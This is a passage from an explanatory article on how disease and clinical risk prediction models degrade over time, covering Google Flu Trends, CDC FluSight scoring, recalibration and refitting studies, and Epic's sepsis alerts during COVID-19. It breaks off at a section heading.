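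The rival explanation is media coverage. Olson and colleagues suggest that news reports changed how people searched and when they went to the doctor, and *Social media* also attributes the overestimates to the prominence of flu in the news. The 2012–13 season was early and moderately severe, so heavy coverage is a plausible reason for that winter's overestimates.

News coverage is a weaker explanation for two years of overestimates, which included the mild 2011–12 season. Lazer and colleagues add that the 2009 version had withstood media panics over bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009. Google had fitted this version to data from 2005–06 and the spring of 2009, however, which weakens this argument because only the estimates for autumn 2009 were a real test.

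Changes to the search engine could have raised the estimates all year, and news coverage could have added a surge in the winter of 2012–13. The evidence for both causes is indirect because Google never published its list of searches, so outside researchers could not recalculate the estimates without the suspect searches.

### Old official data did better

Google's system was useful only if it estimated current flu levels better than the official data already available. In 2010, Goel and colleagues found that it was not much more accurate than a simple projection from CDC figures, which were usually two weeks old. Lazer and colleagues found that by 2013 even three-week-old CDC data gave better estimates than Google's system.

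| Method | Mean absolute error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 |
| Past CDC figures with a seasonal pattern | 0.311 |
| Both combined, with Google's recent errors | 0.232 |

The CDC-only model was a slightly stronger baseline than a persistence forecast because it also used the time of year. Its error was 36% smaller than Google's. Combining Google's estimates with the CDC data gave an error 25% smaller than the CDC-only model's, so the searches contained information that the older CDC data lacked.

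Combining Google's estimates with CDC's delayed reports worked because Google's errors persisted from week to week. Suppose Google's estimate for two weeks ago was 6% and CDC has since reported 4%. If this week's estimate is 7.5%, scaling it by 4/6 gives 5%. Repeating this correction every week is a form of recalibration, and it can remove a steady overestimate even if its cause is unknown. It works less well when the error changes quickly, as it might during a burst of news coverage.

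Google revised the system in October 2013. Lazer and colleagues titled their follow-up paper on the 2013–14 season "Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick". Google stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

### Forecasts filed before the outcome

CDC began a flu forecasting contest, now known as FluSight, in 2013. According to CDC, about 30 teams submitted forecasts each week in the 2025–26 season. Teams submit their forecasts by a weekly deadline and the organisers publish them before the outcome is known, so the forecasts cannot benefit from hindsight. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub used a similar design during the pandemic.

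In 2024–25, teams predicted weekly hospital admissions for flu in 53 places, up to three weeks ahead. For each prediction, they had to supply 23 percentiles, from the 1st to the 99th (*Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*). CDC combines the forecasts into an ensemble by taking the median of the submitted values at each percentile.

### The weighted interval score

The 23 percentiles consist of a median and 11 pairs, and each pair marks the ends of an interval. The 25th and 75th percentiles, for example, enclose a 50% interval. The weighted interval score (WIS) rewards intervals that are narrow and contain the outcome. For an outcome y, a median m and K intervals, it is

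WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (α/2 × width + distance outside)] / (K + ½)

The sum runs over the intervals. α is the forecast probability that the outcome falls outside the interval, so it is 0.5 for a 50% interval and 0.1 for a 90% interval. The distance outside is the gap between the outcome and the nearer end of the interval, or zero if the interval contains the outcome. Lower scores are better, and a forecast with only a median would have a score equal to its absolute error.

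Suppose two teams both predict a median of 100 admissions, one with narrow intervals and the other with wide ones.

| Forecast | 50% interval | 90% interval | WIS if 105 people are admitted | WIS if 140 people are admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 90–110 | 80–120 | 3.8 | 30.8 |
| Wide | 80–120 | 50–150 | 7.0 | 22.0 |

With 140 admissions, the narrow forecast gets 20 points for the median, 5 + 30 for the 50% interval and 2 + 20 for the 90% interval. These add up to 77, and dividing by 2.5 gives a score of 30.8. The narrow forecast scores better than a wider one only when the outcome is close to the median.

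CDC divides each model's weighted interval score (WIS) by a baseline's to get the relative WIS, which is below 1 if the model did better. The baseline is a persistence forecast, with interval widths based on past week-to-week changes.

### How often teams beat the baseline

*Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) found that most teams did worse than the baseline in 2021–22, the first season of hospital admission forecasts. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* covers the next season. In 2024–25, the InfluPaint model ranked 11th of 36 with a relative weighted interval score of 0.71, where a score below 1 beats the baseline, so at least 11 models did better than the baseline (*Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, 2026).

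| Season | Teams' models that beat the baseline | Ensemble's relative WIS |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 5 of 21 | 0.82 |
| 2022–23 | 11 of 16 | 0.77 |
| 2023–24 | 19 of 28 | 0.75 |
| 2024–25 | at least 11 of 36 | 0.60 |

The ensemble's figures for the last two seasons are derived from state-level scores in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026). Its relative score improved in 2024–25 partly because the baseline did much worse. That season had several peaks and rapid changes, so the baseline's average score more than doubled, from 57 to 125 (higher is worse). The ensemble's own score rose from 43 to 75, so its forecasts were less accurate than the season before, although they beat the baseline by more.

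The choice of score can also change the ranking. In 2024–25, InfluPaint ranked first on plain WIS but 11th on relative WIS. A plain average can favour a team that skipped difficult weeks or places, and the relative score is meant to adjust for this. Delphi's *season summary 2025*, by a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, ranks a different model first, PSI-PROF, with an average of 128.6 against the ensemble's 140.8.

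A model's recent accuracy does not reliably predict whether it will do best next. Frutos and colleagues tested ensembles that gave more weight to models with good scores in the previous two, four or six weeks. For national admissions in 2022–23, a weighted mean based on six weeks of scores had an error (WIS) 3.6 times that of CDC's plain median. In 2024–25, a weighted mean based on two weeks of scores was 20% better than the plain median. At least one weighted version beat the plain median each season, but it was not the same version every time, so the researchers suggest that CDC may do best to keep the plain median for now.

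*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) found that CDC's ensemble was among the top forecasts in each of ten seasons, while no single type of model was consistently best. Teams that had taken part for more years tended to be more accurate, possibly because they improved with practice, because weaker teams dropped out, or both.

*Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) compared the ensemble's 2025–26 forecasts with those of Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. Over 16 weekly flu markets, the ensemble did better on every score, and Polymarket ranked in the bottom quarter of the field. Traders could use news and other current information, much as Google's system used searches, but mixing the market's probabilities into the ensemble improved one of three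 scores by less than 1% and the other two not at all. In an early January market, traders put 7.8% of the probability on season totals below the number already recorded.

### Turning points

Forecasts fail most often when an epidemic changes speed or direction. Over the 2022–23 season, the ensemble's 95% intervals for the week ahead contained 86% of outcomes, but in late November 2022, as admissions rose steeply, they contained only 29%. For forecasts four weeks ahead, coverage fell to 15% in the worst week. In 2023–24, according to CDC, the ensemble's 50% intervals missed both the rise in November and the fall in January, and coverage was lowest at the peak.

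Combining forecasts can flatten a peak that every model predicted. If three models each predict 1,000 admissions in one week and 600 in the other two, but each puts the peak in a different week, the median forecast is 600 in all three weeks.

Mathis and colleagues note that the COVID-19 hub's forecasts were also too low while deaths were rising and too high while they were falling. Its ensemble was still the only model to beat the baseline in every location. For flu, only an entry based on human judgement had 95% intervals that contained more than 80% of outcomes from October 2022 to January 2023. That entry included too few forecasts to be ranked for the full season.

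Predictions for a whole season can fail in the same way. Before the winter of 2025–26, CDC expected the peak rate of COVID-19 hospital admissions to be within 20% of the previous winter's peak, or higher. The peak instead fell from 4.2 to 2.0 per 100,000 people, according to CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*. For flu, CDC correctly expected a season of moderate severity.

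### When hospitals report differently

Scoring forecasts prospectively does not protect them from measurement shift, because the outcome still depends on who reports it. Until 2020, FluSight teams predicted the same doctor-visit figure that Google had tried to match. The pandemic changed when people went to the doctor, and COVID-19 also causes flu-like symptoms, so CDC switched to laboratory-confirmed flu admissions for 2021–22.

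Hospitals had to report these admissions from 2 February 2022, while flu was increasing. Reported admissions rose partly because more hospitals were reporting. A model that treated the whole increase as flu would have projected too steep a rise. Mathis and colleagues therefore began scoring forecasts only after two weeks of mandatory reporting.

The switch also left teams with little past data. The new series began in 2020, and Shemetov and Weber (2025), in *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary*, excluded its first two seasons as distorted by the pandemic, leaving two for fitting. They also list incomplete first reports and regular delays among their main difficulties. The short record may help explain why most teams' intervals were too narrow, since two winters contain few examples of a sudden rise.

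Mandatory reporting paused on 1 May 2024. Frutos and colleagues excluded all forecasts for later dates that spring because a fall in the count could have meant either less flu or fewer hospitals reporting.

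## Patient-risk models tested on later years

Some teams forecasting flu admissions in 2024–25 had only two usable winters of data. Hospitals and general practices, by contrast, often hold ten or more years of patient records that include each patient's outcome, so researchers can fit a model to one period, test it on several later ones and measure how fast its accuracy falls.

### Ten training years and one test year

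Zhao, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, studied 107,653 admissions to intensive care at 15 public hospitals in Hong Kong between April 2008 and March 2019. About 17% of the patients died. The 66 inputs, including age, urine output and a consciousness score, came from the patient's background and first 24 hours in intensive care. The researchers used CatBoost, which adds up many small decision trees as XGBoost does, to fit one model to each year from 2008 to 2017. They tested all ten models on patients from 2018.

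The model trained on 2008 data had the lowest AUROC, 0.852. Models trained on newer data generally did better, but the 2013 model scored highest (0.881), slightly above the 2017 model (0.878). Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 2013 patients were an especially good guide to 2018. Chance is a simpler explanation for such a small gap, because each model learned from only about 10,000 admissions. Predictions of how long patients would stay improved more steadily. The average error fell from 2.72 days with 2008 data to 2.62 days with 2017 data, or by about two and a half hours.

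Training on data nine years older therefore lowered the mortality model's AUROC by 0.027, or 0.003 a year. The amount of training data may have mattered as much. In a random split, where each model learned from about 86,000 admissions across all the years, the AUROC was 0.907, 0.029 higher than the 2017 model's. Some of that gap may exist because the 2018 patients were harder to rank. A model trained and tested within 2018 would have shown whether they were, but the researchers did not include one.

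They also did not report whether the predicted risks matched the death rate in 2018. APACHE IV, a score Hong Kong's public hospitals have used since 2007, overestimated deaths from 2008 to 2018, although it ranked patients well (AUROC 0.875). CatBoost had a better Brier score (0.083 against 0.103), but the split was random, so its training data reflected Hong Kong's death rates in every test year. Recalibrating APACHE IV to the same data would have made the comparison fairer.

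### Ten years of cardiovascular risk in England

Li, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues (2022) tested models over a gap of similar length in *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data*, using the records of 1.1 million people aged 35 or over at English general practices. They predicted who would develop heart failure, stroke or coronary heart disease within five years. They compared three established risk scores, three random forests and BEHRT, a Transformer that reads a person's diagnoses, prescriptions and tests in the order they happened.

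In a random split, BEHRT had an AUROC of 0.954 for heart failure, compared with 0.895 for QRISK3, the best established score. The researchers then fitted every model to people whose prediction date fell in 2000 or earlier and tested it on people from each later year up to 2010. Every model's AUROC fell as the gap between training and test years widened, and it fell more for heart failure and stroke than for coronary heart disease. BEHRT and the random forests declined more than the established scores, although BEHRT stayed ahead. BEHRT used several thousand medical codes, so it had far more inputs whose meaning could change.

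Li and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing the inputs in the two periods. Only blood pressure and smoking status had changed noticeably, so they concluded that the link between inputs and disease had probably changed, which is concept shift. Calibration worsened most for heart failure. The rate of new heart failure had also changed substantially, while the rates of stroke and coronary heart disease had not.

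### Sepsis predictions per 100 patients

How much a fall in AUROC matters depends on the decisions based on the prediction. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) expressed the fall in terms of missed cases and false alarms. They used intensive-care records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The records are grouped into three-year periods because the hospital's public database hides exact dates. Neural networks used data available four hours after admission to predict four outcomes: death, a long stay, the need for a ventilator, and sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection).

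Networks fitted to data from 2008–2010 were tested on each later group of patients. Sepsis predictions worsened most. On patients from 2017–2019, the old network's AUROC for sepsis was 0.090 below that of a network fitted to 2017–2019 data. Predictions of long stays also worsened, while predictions of death and ventilation changed less.

Suppose doctors act whenever the predicted risk of sepsis is above 10%. Among 100 patients, about 11 will develop sepsis.

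| Network fitted to | Tested on | Sepsis cases missed, of 11 | False alarms, among 89 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

A hospital that kept the old network would have missed one more case and had seven more false alarms than expected from the original test. The share of alarms that were correct would have fallen from 22% to 16%. A network fitted to 2017–2019 data did about as well on the later patients as the old network had on patients from its own period, so the decline cannot be explained by the later patients being harder to predict.

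The network fitted to 2008–2016 data missed the fewest cases but had six more false alarms than the network fitted to 2017–2019 data. At a fixed threshold, a model that predicts higher risk for everyone finds more cases but also produces more false alarms, so comparing models on a single column of the table can be misleading.

### When the hospital changes its software

Every record in that study came from MetaVision, the software the Boston hospital adopted in 2008. An older version of the database also includes earlier patients, whose data were recorded in a system called CareVue. The two systems used different codes for the same measurements. For example, heart rate was item 211 in CareVue and 220045 in MetaVision.

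Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, measured how much performance models lose on later years. Most researchers could not do this because the public data replaced the real dates with invented ones between 2100 and 2200. Nestor and colleagues obtained the true years for 21,877 intensive-care stays from 2001 to 2012. They predicted deaths from each stay's first 24 hours of data, refitting each model every year on all earlier years.

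When models used raw item codes, refitting could not help at first. A model fitted to CareVue years learns how a high value of item 211, the CareVue code for heart rate, affects the risk of death. For a MetaVision patient, item 211 is empty and heart rate is recorded in a different column, which was empty for every patient in the training data. Only the recording of heart rate has changed, so this is a pure measurement shift.

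The researchers made a second version of the data by using medical knowledge to merge the 181 codes into 68 groups. Items 211 and 220045 became one heart-rate input, and three different blood-glucose tests became one glucose input. The table shows the average AUROC over the test years and the largest drop in AUROC from the first test year to any later one. The GRU-D is a network similar to the LSTM, but it also uses the time since each measurement.

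| Model | Average, raw codes | Average, grouped codes | Largest fall, raw codes | Largest fall, grouped codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Most models using raw codes did not recover quickly, even as MetaVision patients entered the training data. The GRU-D began to recover after about two years. Automatically grouping codes by their written descriptions helped the logistic regression and the GRU-D somewhat, but not the random forest or the LSTM. The expert-defined groups worked best, but someone has to build them by hand for each database.

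A random split would have hidden most of this drop in performance. The random forest on raw codes had an AUROC of 0.82 on a random split, because the training data included patients from both systems, but averaged 0.76 over future years. With grouped codes, the two figures were 0.86 and 0.85.

US hospitals switched their diagnosis codes from the ninth to the tenth version of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) in October 2015. In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026) predicted suicide attempts from records that span the switch, merging both sets of codes into broader diagnostic groups called PheCodes. They tested the models on patients from 2020. When the training data ended in 2015 instead of 2016, the AUROC fell from 0.869 to 0.863 for their own method and from 0.850 to 0.833 for a rival method. The study did not test ungrouped codes,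 so the benefit of grouping here is unknown.

### A thousand prediction tasks

Studies of a single hospital or outcome give little evidence of how common these failures are. In *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) searched for them in the records of over 1.6 million people, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. They predicted whether each of 242 outcomes, such as a new diabetes diagnosis, an abnormal laboratory result or a colonoscopy, would occur in the next three months. Each outcome in each year from 2015 to 2020 was one task, and 1,010 tasks had enough data to examine.

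For each task, the test had four steps:

1. Fit one logistic regression to last year's data and another to this year's.
2. Apply both models to the same people, a part of this year's data that neither model has seen.
3. Swap the two models' predictions at random many times, to see how often chance alone would produce an equally large gap in AUROC.
4. Report a shift only if the gap exceeds 0.01 and passes a correction that limits false discoveries to about 5% of those reported.

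The researchers found a shift in 98 tasks (9.7%), 62 of them in 2020. No year had more than 242 tasks, so shifts affected at least a quarter of the tasks in 2020 and fewer than 5% of those in earlier years. Outside the pandemic, a year-old model could nearly always rank patients as well as a new one.

Of the 36 earlier shifts, 32 concerned laboratory results, and several of these came from changes in how results were recorded. Between 2017 and 2018, laboratories switched from one formula for estimating kidney function to another, and each formula had its own codes. A model that correctly predicted poor kidney function in 2018 could be marked wrong because the result was now recorded under a different code. After Ji and colleagues merged the six kidney codes into one outcome, the 2017 and 2018 models both had an AUROC of about 0.91 in 2018.

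Other shifts came from changes in care or payment. After Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people, stopped paying for specialist consultations in hospital, the share of heart failure patients who had one within three months fell from 7.5% to 1.8%. The share in the whole population fell only from 0.52% to 0.35%. Patients with heart failure were now much less likely to have a consultation than before, which is a concept shift. In 2020, claims for diabetes fell while prescriptions for metformin, a common diabetes drug, rose. Patients were seeing their doctors less, so the fall in claims probably did not mean that diabetes had become rarer.

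Ji and colleagues also tried the more common test, which compares an old model's score this year with its own score last year. It flagged 72 tasks, but in 35 of them a new model did no better, so updating would not have helped. It also missed 61 of the 98 real shifts. For colonoscopies in 2020, for example, the 2019 model scored higher than it had the year before, but a model fitted to 2020 scored higher still. The child-mortality models in Bangladesh also needed a comparison between an old and a new model on the same people.

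The researchers also searched for subgroups in which the old model did worse, and found at least one in 93.0% of tasks. This figure is less alarming than it seems, because the search can use the outcome to define a subgroup. A group such as "people aged 45 to 50 who turned out to have cancer" helps explain a shift afterward, but a doctor cannot know who belongs to it when the prediction is made.

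### Why calibration often fails first

The test in the claims study used AUROC, so it could not detect a change that raised or lowered everyone's risk equally. Common changes such as better care, earlier discharge or more complete coding tend to move many patients' risks in the same direction, which makes the predicted risks too high or too low but leaves the order of patients almost unchanged. AUROC falls when a change reorders patients, as the Boston software change did by erasing the inputs that separated sick patients from very sick ones. It also falls when patients become more alike, because their risks are then harder to tell apart.

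Davis and colleagues, as described by Van Calster and colleagues, trained models to predict kidney injury on 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested them on admissions up to 2012. The AUROC stayed around 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated the risk. The share of patients with a kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, so a model that kept predicting 7.7% on average would have been about a quarter too high. The real error may have been larger, because later patients were older and more of them had diabetes or cancer, which would tend to raise the predictions.

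Davis's thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, compares seven methods for predicting kidney injury and death within 30 days of admission. All seven kept their discrimination but lost calibration. Random forests and neural networks lost less calibration than regressions.

Testing a model on later data can show which part of it has gone wrong. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of intensive care in Poland, explains how to do this with two standard measures, the calibration slope and intercept. If the slope stays near 1 but the intercept moves away from 0, the overall level of risk has drifted but the weights on the inputs still hold. If the slope moves away from 1, the weights no longer fit.

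*Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* reports that the model underestimated risk in more recent patients. Its AUROC was 0.793 and its calibration slope was 0.994, close to the ideal of 1, but its predictions were too low by 0.283 on the logit scale. The actual odds of the outcome were therefore about a third higher than predicted (e^0.283 ≈ 1.33), so a patient with a predicted risk of 20% had an actual risk of about 25%.

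Models can also overestimate risk in later years. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* fitted a model of severe tooth loss to a 2016 US survey and applied it to later rounds. By 2024 the model's AUROC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but the ratio of observed to expected cases had fallen from 1.01 to 0.79.

### Recalibration

If only the level is wrong, the cheapest remedy is recalibration. A common form is the Platt scaling that Fahim and colleagues used in Bangladesh, written here in terms of the old risk:

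logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(old risk)

Estimating a alone, with b fixed at 1, corrects the average predicted risk. Estimating b as well also corrects predictions that are too extreme or not extreme enough. Either correction needs only a sample of recent patients with known outcomes.

*Development and Temporal Validation of a Discharge-Based Administrative Data Risk Model* tested predictions of unplanned returns to hospital after surgery for cancer of the womb lining. The AUROC was 0.708 for patients in 2020–2021 and 0.713 for those in 2022. Recalibration did not change either value because it does not change the ranking of patients. In 2020–2021, the original risks were slightly too low for low-risk patients and slightly too high for high-risk ones, so adjusting the intercept alone would have improved predictions for one group and worsened them for the other. Adjusting both the intercept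 and the slope brought the predictions close to the observed rates.

Recalibration gives much of the improvement of a full refit. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* compares several updates of a model that predicts how an early pregnancy will develop when a scan cannot locate it. The scores below are for later patients, and lower is better.

| Update | Brier score |
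|---|---|
| None | 0.172 |
| Adjust the level (a) | 0.165 |
| Adjust the level and spread (a and b) | 0.158 |
| Refit all weights | 0.157 |
| Refit and allow new curve shapes | 0.153 |
| Also add a new input, the hormone progesterone | 0.150 |

Adjusting only the level and spread of the predictions gave over 90% of the gain from refitting all the weights. Part of that gain came from correcting the original model's overfitting, which would have been necessary even if nothing had changed over time. Adding new information about the patients improved the predictions more than refitting the weights on the old information.

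### Refitting on recent data

Refitting re-estimates every weight, so it can correct for concept shift as well as for predictions that are too high or too low overall. It needs more data than recalibration because each weight has to come from recent patients. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, every kind of regular update beat leaving the model alone, but refitting never beat recalibration and often needed much more data to do as well. Recalibration did best with frequent updates based on the newest patients.

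Updating can also make a model worse when nothing has changed. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* simulated patients whose event rate rose, fell or stayed constant. With a constant rate, updated models were slightly worse calibrated than the original, because each update followed chance variation in the latest sample. With a rising or falling rate, the gap between the original model's overall predicted risk and the actual event rate grew at every step, but the model still ranked patients as well as the updated models did.

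A hospital can save effort by updating a model only when a check shows a need. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* summarises a test of this approach by Davis and colleagues, who used a model predicting kidney injury after a heart procedure. Over six years, their checks indicated a need for one refit and two recalibrations. The updated model was well calibrated, while the original overpredicted the risk.

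Refitting helps when a model's ranking of patients has worsened. In the Boston study, networks fitted to 2008–2016 data had an AUROC up to 0.049 higher on 2017–2019 patients than networks fitted to 2008–2010 data. Their AUROC was still up to 0.071 lower than that of networks fitted to 2017–2019 data, which no hospital could have had in time.

Long prediction periods lengthen the delay before new data can be used for training. To learn who develops heart failure within five years, researchers must wait five years, so a model for use in 2005 can learn only from people whose prediction date was in 2000 or earlier. Li and colleagues applied this limit when they refitted their models each year. The AUROC then changed by less than 2% from one test year to the next, but calibration barely improved, especially for heart failure. They conclude that updating can correct for concept shift but not for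 a change in how common the disease is.

Refitting can correct miscalibration, because a model refitted to people with a new disease rate will learn that rate. The refitted models probably stayed miscalibrated because their newest training data were five years old and they also kept all the older data, so they learned the average rate of earlier decades. A team predicting five-year risk could recalibrate sooner by using one-year outcomes, if it is willing to assume that risks in the first year and the next four change together.

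### Giving recent years more weight

A compromise between using all the data and using only the newest is to make each patient count for less as their record ages. The cost is a smaller effective sample. If ten years each have the same number of patients and the weight halves with every year of age, the statistical precision is about that of three full years:

(1 + ½ + ¼ + …)² / (1 + ¼ + 1/16 + …) = 4 / (4/3) = 3

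Xiong and colleagues compared the longest and shortest training windows on their suicide data. Models trained on all years up to a cut-off had an average AUROC of 0.800 on patients from the last training year, compared with 0.763 for models trained on that year alone. On 2020 patients, models with earlier cut-offs averaged 0.846 when trained on all their years and 0.829 when trained on only the last. Suicide attempts are rare, so discarding old cases hurt performance more than keeping outdated ones. Training on the full history also gave most models their best and steadiest results in the Boston data with grouped codes. A short window should do better when a single year has plenty of cases or when coding has just changed.

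### Training for patterns that stay stable

Recalibration and refitting adjust a model after a shift has happened. Domain generalisation is meant to prepare a model beforehand, by treating each past period as a separate environment and looking for patterns that hold in all of them. Domain adaptation, a related approach, also uses data from new patients whose outcomes are not yet known.

Guo and colleagues tested several such methods on the Boston data:

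- Group distributionally robust optimisation gives most weight to whichever period the network currently predicts worst.
- Invariant risk minimisation looks for an internal summary of the patient for which the same final formula works best in every period.
- Adversarial learning trains a second network to guess which period a patient came from, and trains the main network to make that guess as hard as possible.
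- Two further methods push the networks' summaries or predictions to have similar distributions in every period.

Compared with ordinary networks trained on the same years, 2008–2016, some of the special methods did slightly better and some slightly worse, and none was reliably better across the four outcomes. For sepsis, adversarial learning with 1,500 unlabelled patients from 2017–2019 and the ordinary network both missed three cases per 100 patients, and adversarial learning had 28 false alarms instead of 29. When the researchers used the data to choose how strongly to apply each method, they usually got a setting so weak that it hardly affected training. Stronger settings did not help.

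Training a network to make records from different periods look alike can remove real information. If more patients in recent years are seriously ill, the records from those years should look different, and a network trained to hide that difference loses some of its ability to recognise serious illness. Guo and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that matching distributions fails when the outcome rate, or its link with the inputs, has changed, which are the changes hospitals most need protection from.

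### ADAPT and the range of plausible futures

Xiong and colleagues' method, called ADAPT, makes a narrower assumption, that future weights will be close to some mixture of past and present ones. The researchers used the records of mental-health patients at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, to predict suicide attempts within a year. ADAPT has three steps:

1. Fit a separate logistic regression to each past year and one to the latest year.
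2. Form weighted averages of these models' coefficients, and keep only the mixtures that predict well on recent patients held back for the purpose.
3. Choose the coefficients that perform best against the worst case among the mixtures that remain.

If a past overdose had a coefficient of 0.4 in the oldest model, 0.6 in a middle one and 0.8 in the latest, every mixture of the models would have a coefficient between 0.4 and 0.8. ADAPT therefore allows for a return to older patterns, but not for a trend that continues to 1.0. The researchers describe the mixture assumption as a useful constraint that need not hold exactly, and say that an unprecedented event such as a new pandemic would need other methods as well.

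The researchers tested models with different training cut-off years on 2020 patients at Mass General Brigham and at Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina. None of these patients' records were used to fit the models. They measured ageing as the AUROC an old model loses relative to a fresh one, divided by the amount by which the fresh model's AUROC exceeds 0.5. If a fresh model scores 0.80 and an old one 0.77, the loss is 0.03/0.30, or 10%. Three of the rival methods in the table also combine years. Pooling fits one model to all the years, TransGLM pulls the latest model towards similar older ones, and Maximin guards against poor performance in the worst past year.

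| Method | AUROC on 2020 patients, Mass General Brigham | AUROC on 2020 patients, Duke | Loss after 2 years | Loss after 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.881 | 0.800 | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| TransGLM | 0.850 | 0.770 | 6.5% | 18.0% |
| All years pooled | 0.846 | 0.771 | 5.1% | 12.1% |
| Latest year only | 0.829 | 0.758 | – | over 17% |
| Maximin | 0.808 | 0.730 | 3.5% | 5.2% |

ADAPT gained 0.035 over pooling at Mass General Brigham and 0.029 at Duke. At Mass General Brigham, it lost about half as much as pooling after two years. Maximin lost the least there after eight years, but it started from the lowest AUROC, so it had less room to fall.

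By the same measure, the Hong Kong model fitted to 2008 scored 7% lower than the one fitted to 2017. The suicide models fitted to a single year lost more than twice as much over eight years. Blood pressure and urine output mean much the same in any year, whereas suicide models depend on which diagnoses doctors choose to record and are trained on far fewer cases.

Xiong and colleagues simulated each new year's coefficients largely by mixing those of earlier years. This is close to what ADAPT assumes, so ADAPT was likely to do well in the simulations. The hospital results are stronger evidence, but they cover only discrimination. The researchers kept every suicide attempt and sampled only 20 other patients for each one, so attempts are much more common in the study data than in practice. A hospital would have to recalibrate the scores to its own patients before acting on a risk threshold.

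## The Epic sepsis alarm and drift monitoring

In 2018, Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff about sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals switched it on. Every 15 minutes, the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, intended as the percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. Staff receive an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses. According to *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, published by the University of Michigan, the university's hospitals used a threshold of 6.

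In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the university paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many.

### More alerts from fewer patients

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted sepsis alerts at Michigan and three other health systems from November 2019 to April 2020. They used a threshold of 6 at every hospital, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals by the week of their first COVID-19 case.

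| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first and fifth rows, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%.

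The patients may really have been sicker. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were gone. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the remaining 6,634 would have produced the original 953 alerts, a share of 14%. The missing patients therefore explain less than half of the rise from 9% to 21%, and none of the 410 extra alerts a day. Those alerts probably came mostly from new COVID-19 patients. More than a quarter of people admitted in the first wave needed intensive care or died.

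The model may also have scored COVID-19 patients too high. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, 2021) call Michigan's alerts spurious and argue that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. If so, this was a concept shift, because the same fever now implied a different risk. An influx of sicker patients alone would be a covariate shift, and the alerts could have been as accurate as before.

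Karandeep Singh, who chaired the Michigan committee that stopped the alerts, co-wrote both papers. The study of 24 hospitals, published four months after the letter, is more cautious and allows for either explanation. It did not measure the proportion of patients with alerts who developed sepsis. If that proportion held steady through April 2020, sicker patients would be the better explanation, but if it dropped, the model's scores were probably too high.

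Even that check would have been hard to interpret. Researchers usually identify sepsis with the Sepsis-3 criteria, which require signs of organ failure and a suspected infection. An infection counts as suspected if doctors ordered both a culture and antibiotics. It need not be bacterial, so an alert for a COVID-19 patient who received antibiotics as a precaution could count as correct. Wong and colleagues point out that many hospitals' sepsis procedures assume a bacterial infection. An accurate alert could therefore still have prompted the wrong response, so the pause was reasonable under either explanation.

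### The first version in ordinary use

The model also performed poorly outside the first wave. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes a test at a large academic hospital in which the model had an AUROC of 0.63, missed two thirds of sepsis cases and raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays.

Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, examined 145,885 visits to two Houston emergency departments in 2023. The alarm went off in the six hours before onset in only 14.7% of sepsis cases. In half of the visits with both an alarm and sepsis, the alarm came after the sepsis began. One likely reason for these poor results is that this version used antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor who already suspected an infection could raise the score by ordering antibiotics.

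### Version 2 at four health systems

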